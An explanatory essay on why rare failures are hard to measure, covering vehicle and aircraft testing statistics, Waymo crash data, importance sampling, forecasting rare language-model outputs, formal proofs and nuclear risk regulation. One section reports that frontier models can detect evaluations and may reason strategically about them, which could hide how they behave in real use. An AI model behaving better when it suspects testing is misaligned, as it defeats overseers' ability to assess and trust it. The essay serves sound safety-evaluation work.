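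Suppose the vehicle completes 10,000 approaches without a miss, 100 of them in fog. The upper bound on the miss rate is 0.03% overall but 3% in fog, thirty times the threshold of 0.1%. If the true miss rate in fog were 0.4%, the vehicle should stop in fog, yet 100 foggy approaches would produce no misses two times out of three. The engineers would need 3,000 foggy approaches without a miss to lower the bound to 0.1%, which would take 300,000 approaches in total if fog occurred at its natural frequency.

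### Aircraft software and test miles

Engineers met this limit long before machine learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

10 hours / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

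One copy of the system would take about 1.1 million years of testing to produce one failure on average, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years.

They then examined two proposed shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, the target is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

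The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the software. If three programs each fail independently on 1 input in 1,000, all three fail on the same input only 1 time in a billion. But if 1% of each program's failures come from a mistake that all three teams made, they fail together on 1 input in 100,000. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates. An ensemble has the same weakness if its members all rely on the same spurious correlation.

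*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing of software, but with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same kind of calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to support each of three conclusions about deaths, and how long that would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

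| Conclusion, with 95% confidence | Calculation | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is at most the human rate, after no deaths | ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate is known to within 20% | (1.96/0.2)²/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ × (2.487/(0.218 × 10⁻⁸))² | 11 billion | About 500 years |

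In the last row, 0.872 is the fleet's rate per 100 million miles and 0.218 is the difference between that and the human rate. The factor 2.487 is set so that the test has an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

All these figures ignore what engineers know from designing the vehicle. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that nobody would build a car without many precautions, so driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence people already have. Suppose the miss rate is either 0.0001 or 0.002. An engineer who initially gives the higher rate a 10% probability will give it 1.6% after 1,000 approaches without a miss, while one who starts at 50% will still give it 13%. The post accepts that strong claims remain hard to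 prove, because the conclusion depends so heavily on the initial belief.

### Driverless cars by 2026

Google's driverless fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven about 200 times as far. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and links to a report that puts the distance at 271 million miles. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance alone would move a count of 185 by about 27 either way, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

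An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body that insurers fund, found a similar pattern. Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. A flawed comparison group could therefore distort this comparison more than chance does.

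There is less evidence about rarer harms. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's largest reduction for serious crashes, but that figure covers fewer events than the one for all injuries. At the 2013 human rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. However, a large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of about 580 million miles that allowed two deaths would have a more than 85% chance of showing that they were safer.

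Averages over cities have the same problem as averages over weather. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as the exception. A city that contributed 2.5 million miles to the study would have about three crashes at the average rate, but that count is compatible with any rate from 0.25 to 3.5 crashes per million miles.

Most of these miles also came after the decision to carry passengers, so they can justify expanding the service but could not have justified starting it.

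### Test the hard conditions on purpose

The engineers can stage fog instead of waiting for it. If they run half of 10,000 approaches in fog and see no failures in those runs, they can bound the failure rate in fog at 0.06%, which is below the threshold. They then have to reweight the results, because fog is far more common in the test than on the roads.

Suppose the model misses 20 obstacles in the 5,000 foggy approaches and 2 in the 5,000 clear ones. The raw miss rate is 0.22%, but the estimate for roads with 1% fog is

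0.99 × 0.0004 + 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.00044

If fog later rises to 10% of approaches, the engineers can recalculate the overall rate with the new shares and get 0.00076 without new tests. The separate rates also show that the vehicle should stop in fog and probably proceed otherwise, although two misses leave a wide margin of error.

This method assumes that staged fog resembles real fog and that the engineers thought of fog. Correct shares are also needed for the reweighted total, though not for the decision in fog.

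### A worked importance-sampling estimate

Importance sampling applies the same idea to simulated cases. The engineers draw cases from a distribution Q in which failures are common, then weight each failure by the probability of that case under the real distribution P divided by its probability under Q:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all failures

Suppose 1% of approaches have fog and 1 in 1,000 has a grey trailer across the road, independently of the fog. The two coincide once in 100,000 approaches. The engineers set the simulator to produce each of them half the time and run it 1,000 times, so about 250 runs have both. In fog, the model makes these errors:

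| Simulated conditions | Misses | Weight of each miss | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and trailer | 100 | (0.01/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 0.00004 | 0.004 |
| Fog and some other obstacle | 2 | (0.01/0.5) × (0.999/0.5) ≈ 0.04 | 0.08 |

The estimated rate of misses in fog is 0.084/1,000 = 0.000084 per approach. Plain simulation would need about 1.2 million runs to produce 100 such misses.

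But two of the 102 misses account for 95% of the estimate. If the simulator had happened to produce neither, the engineers would have reported 0.000004, about 20 times lower. The simulator concentrated on trailers, while most of the real danger in fog came from ordinary obstacles, which it had made less common. Importance sampling is reliable only if Q produces plenty of every kind of failure that matters, so the engineers need a fair idea of which conditions cause failures before they start. They also need a realistic simulator and the true frequencies of fog and trailers.

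### Rare outputs of language models

Language models make the problem more pressing because they handle so many requests. If a service answers a billion requests a day, an output with a probability of 10⁻⁸ will appear about ten times a day. If an output's probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no instance of it, so plain sampling cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has a given property when its inputs come from a given distribution. It studies the simplest case, in which a model gives one particular word or word fragment as its most likely next output. Importance sampling estimated these probabilities better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and both beat plain sampling.

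*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead reaches a rare output in stages. The method gives each input a score for how close the model came to the output, and splits the tiny probability into a product of larger ones:

P(failure) = P(passing level 1) × P(passing level 2, given level 1) × …

If one case in ten passes each of six levels, the estimated failure probability is the product of the six fractions, 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 cases per level, this estimate takes 6,000 runs and has a typical error of about 23% under ideal conditions. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision. For the vehicle, the score could be the smallest gap between the car and an obstacle. Near misses would then give information about collisions, as long as collisions develop out of near misses. A collision with an obstacle that the camera never registers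 may not develop that way.

The paper also proposes a way to score the estimates, since an estimate that is too low can hide a real failure and one that is too high wastes the auditors' effort. Squared error would be a poor choice. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than one of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but only the estimate of zero would lead someone to ignore the danger.

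### Extrapolate from the tail

When a model will receive far more queries in use than in testing, developers can extrapolate from the test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. For a fixed harmful text, developers can calculate even very small values by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to successive fragments of the text. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that in the tail the logarithm of the share of queries with an elicitation probability above p is roughly a straight-line function of −log(−log p). The method fits the line to the riskiest test queries and extends it to higher values of p.

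Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10⁻⁹ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries multiplied the exponent by two thirds. A straight-line extrapolation implies that the next tenfold increase will do the same, giving a probability of 10⁻⁴ among 10,000 queries.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ | Test |
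| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

A model that looks harmless over 1,000 queries could therefore be fairly likely to produce the harmful text on the worst query in a million. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts from smaller sets of queries against larger sets, and found that they predicted the highest probabilities of harmful text across up to three orders of magnitude of query volume.

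A newer test checked a related forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that at least one of n new queries has a risk above some level τ:

1 − (share of queries with a risk of at most τ)^n

If one query in 10,000 exceeds τ, the probability that at least one does is 10% for 1,000 queries, 63% for 10,000 and 95% for 30,000. The paper used 309 questions in 25 phrasings each, or 7,725 queries. Estimates from 30% of them reliably approximated the observed frequencies in the other 70%, at several levels of harmfulness. This is good evidence that the estimates are robust to sampling error. But both parts came from the same collection, and the larger was only about 2.3 times the size of the smaller, so the result is little evidence that the estimates would hold for new kinds of question or a million-fold extrapolation.

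Jones and colleagues hope that, for many kinds of risk, past queries will represent future ones. They compare this assumption with the one behind adversarial search, in which testers look for an input that triggers the behaviour. Testers can find inputs too strange ever to occur in use, and they can miss real dangers by searching the wrong kinds of input. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts during deployment, when developers can see the actual queries.

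### Proof over a bounded set of inputs

A proof can cover every input in a set, however rare, without any probabilities. Suppose the vehicle travels at no more than 50 km/h, reacts within 0.2 seconds and slows by at least 6 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is then at most

13.9 × 0.2 + 13.9²/(2 × 6) ≈ 18.9 metres

If the distance sensor is never wrong by more than a metre, a vehicle that brakes as soon as it measures 20 metres to a stationary object will always stop in time. No number of test drives could establish this for every speed and sensor error within the limits.

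A shift can still invalidate the proof by making one of its assumptions false. On ice, the vehicle might decelerate at only 2 metres per second squared, which would increase its stopping distance to 51 metres. The proof also assumes that the sensor has detected the object. To prove that the camera will detect every trailer, the engineers would have to define mathematically all the images that show one, and nobody knows how to do that. They can prove that small changes to a particular image won't change the model's answer, but that proof doesn't cover images from unfamiliar roads.

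Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems need such mathematical methods, and that proofs are feasible only if engineers design the system to make them so. For the vehicle, this favours putting the emergency brake in a small separate program whose behaviour the engineers can prove, and leaving only detection to the learned model. Testing then has to establish a detection rate instead of the safety of the whole vehicle.

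### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Every statistical method above assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This is doubtful for the most capable language models. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the research institute IAPS, cites work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic showing that frontier models can distinguish evaluations from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically.

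The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026). In its own account, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

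A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. But if it behaved better whenever it suspected a test, only the remaining 4% of runs would show how it behaves in use. Of 3,000 trials without a failure, only 120 would count, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.5% instead of 0.1%. More trials of the same kind would lower that bound only slowly, as with rare fog. Testers can make evaluations more realistic, for example by replaying real requests, and developers can check random samples of the model's work after release.

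### Fixed accidents and calculated risks in nuclear power

Regulators of nuclear power have long combined a worst-case criterion with an average-case one. The General Design Criteria that the US government adopted in 1971 require a plant to withstand certain severe events, called design-basis accidents. The best known is the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. The emergency cooling has to work even if one of its components fails at the same time, and a related rule limits the temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,200°F, about 1,200°C. The plant has to meet these requirements even if its designer can show that such a break is very unlikely.

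Probabilistic risk assessment adds up the chances of all the accident sequences that analysts can identify. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, a small leak occurs once in 100 years, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000 after either. Large breaks then damage the core once in 10 million years and small leaks once in 100,000 years, so small leaks contribute 100 times as much risk. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, drew attention to small leaks and human error. Four years later, a stuck-open valve and operators who misread the situation led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

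The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, shows how the two criteria can be used together when the owner of a nuclear plant wants to change the plant's approved design or operation. The owner calculates how much the change would raise the yearly probability of core damage.

| Increase in yearly probability | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | The regulator considers the change |
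| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | It considers the change only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | It does not normally consider the change |

The owner compares the mean over the uncertain inputs with these limits, as someone who minimises average-case risk would. Even if the mean is low, the change must also preserve safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection), so that safety does not depend on the calculation being right.

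By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years of reactor operation without core damage to show that the core-damage rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year. That is more operating time than all the world's power reactors have accumulated. Analysts therefore have to calculate the rate by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps in each accident sequence, and the result depends on how well they know each step and whether they have listed every sequence.

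Planning for a fixed set of accidents has a similar limit. The operators of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The tsunami that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres high and flooded the emergency generators of several reactors at once, although these backups were supposed to fail independently.
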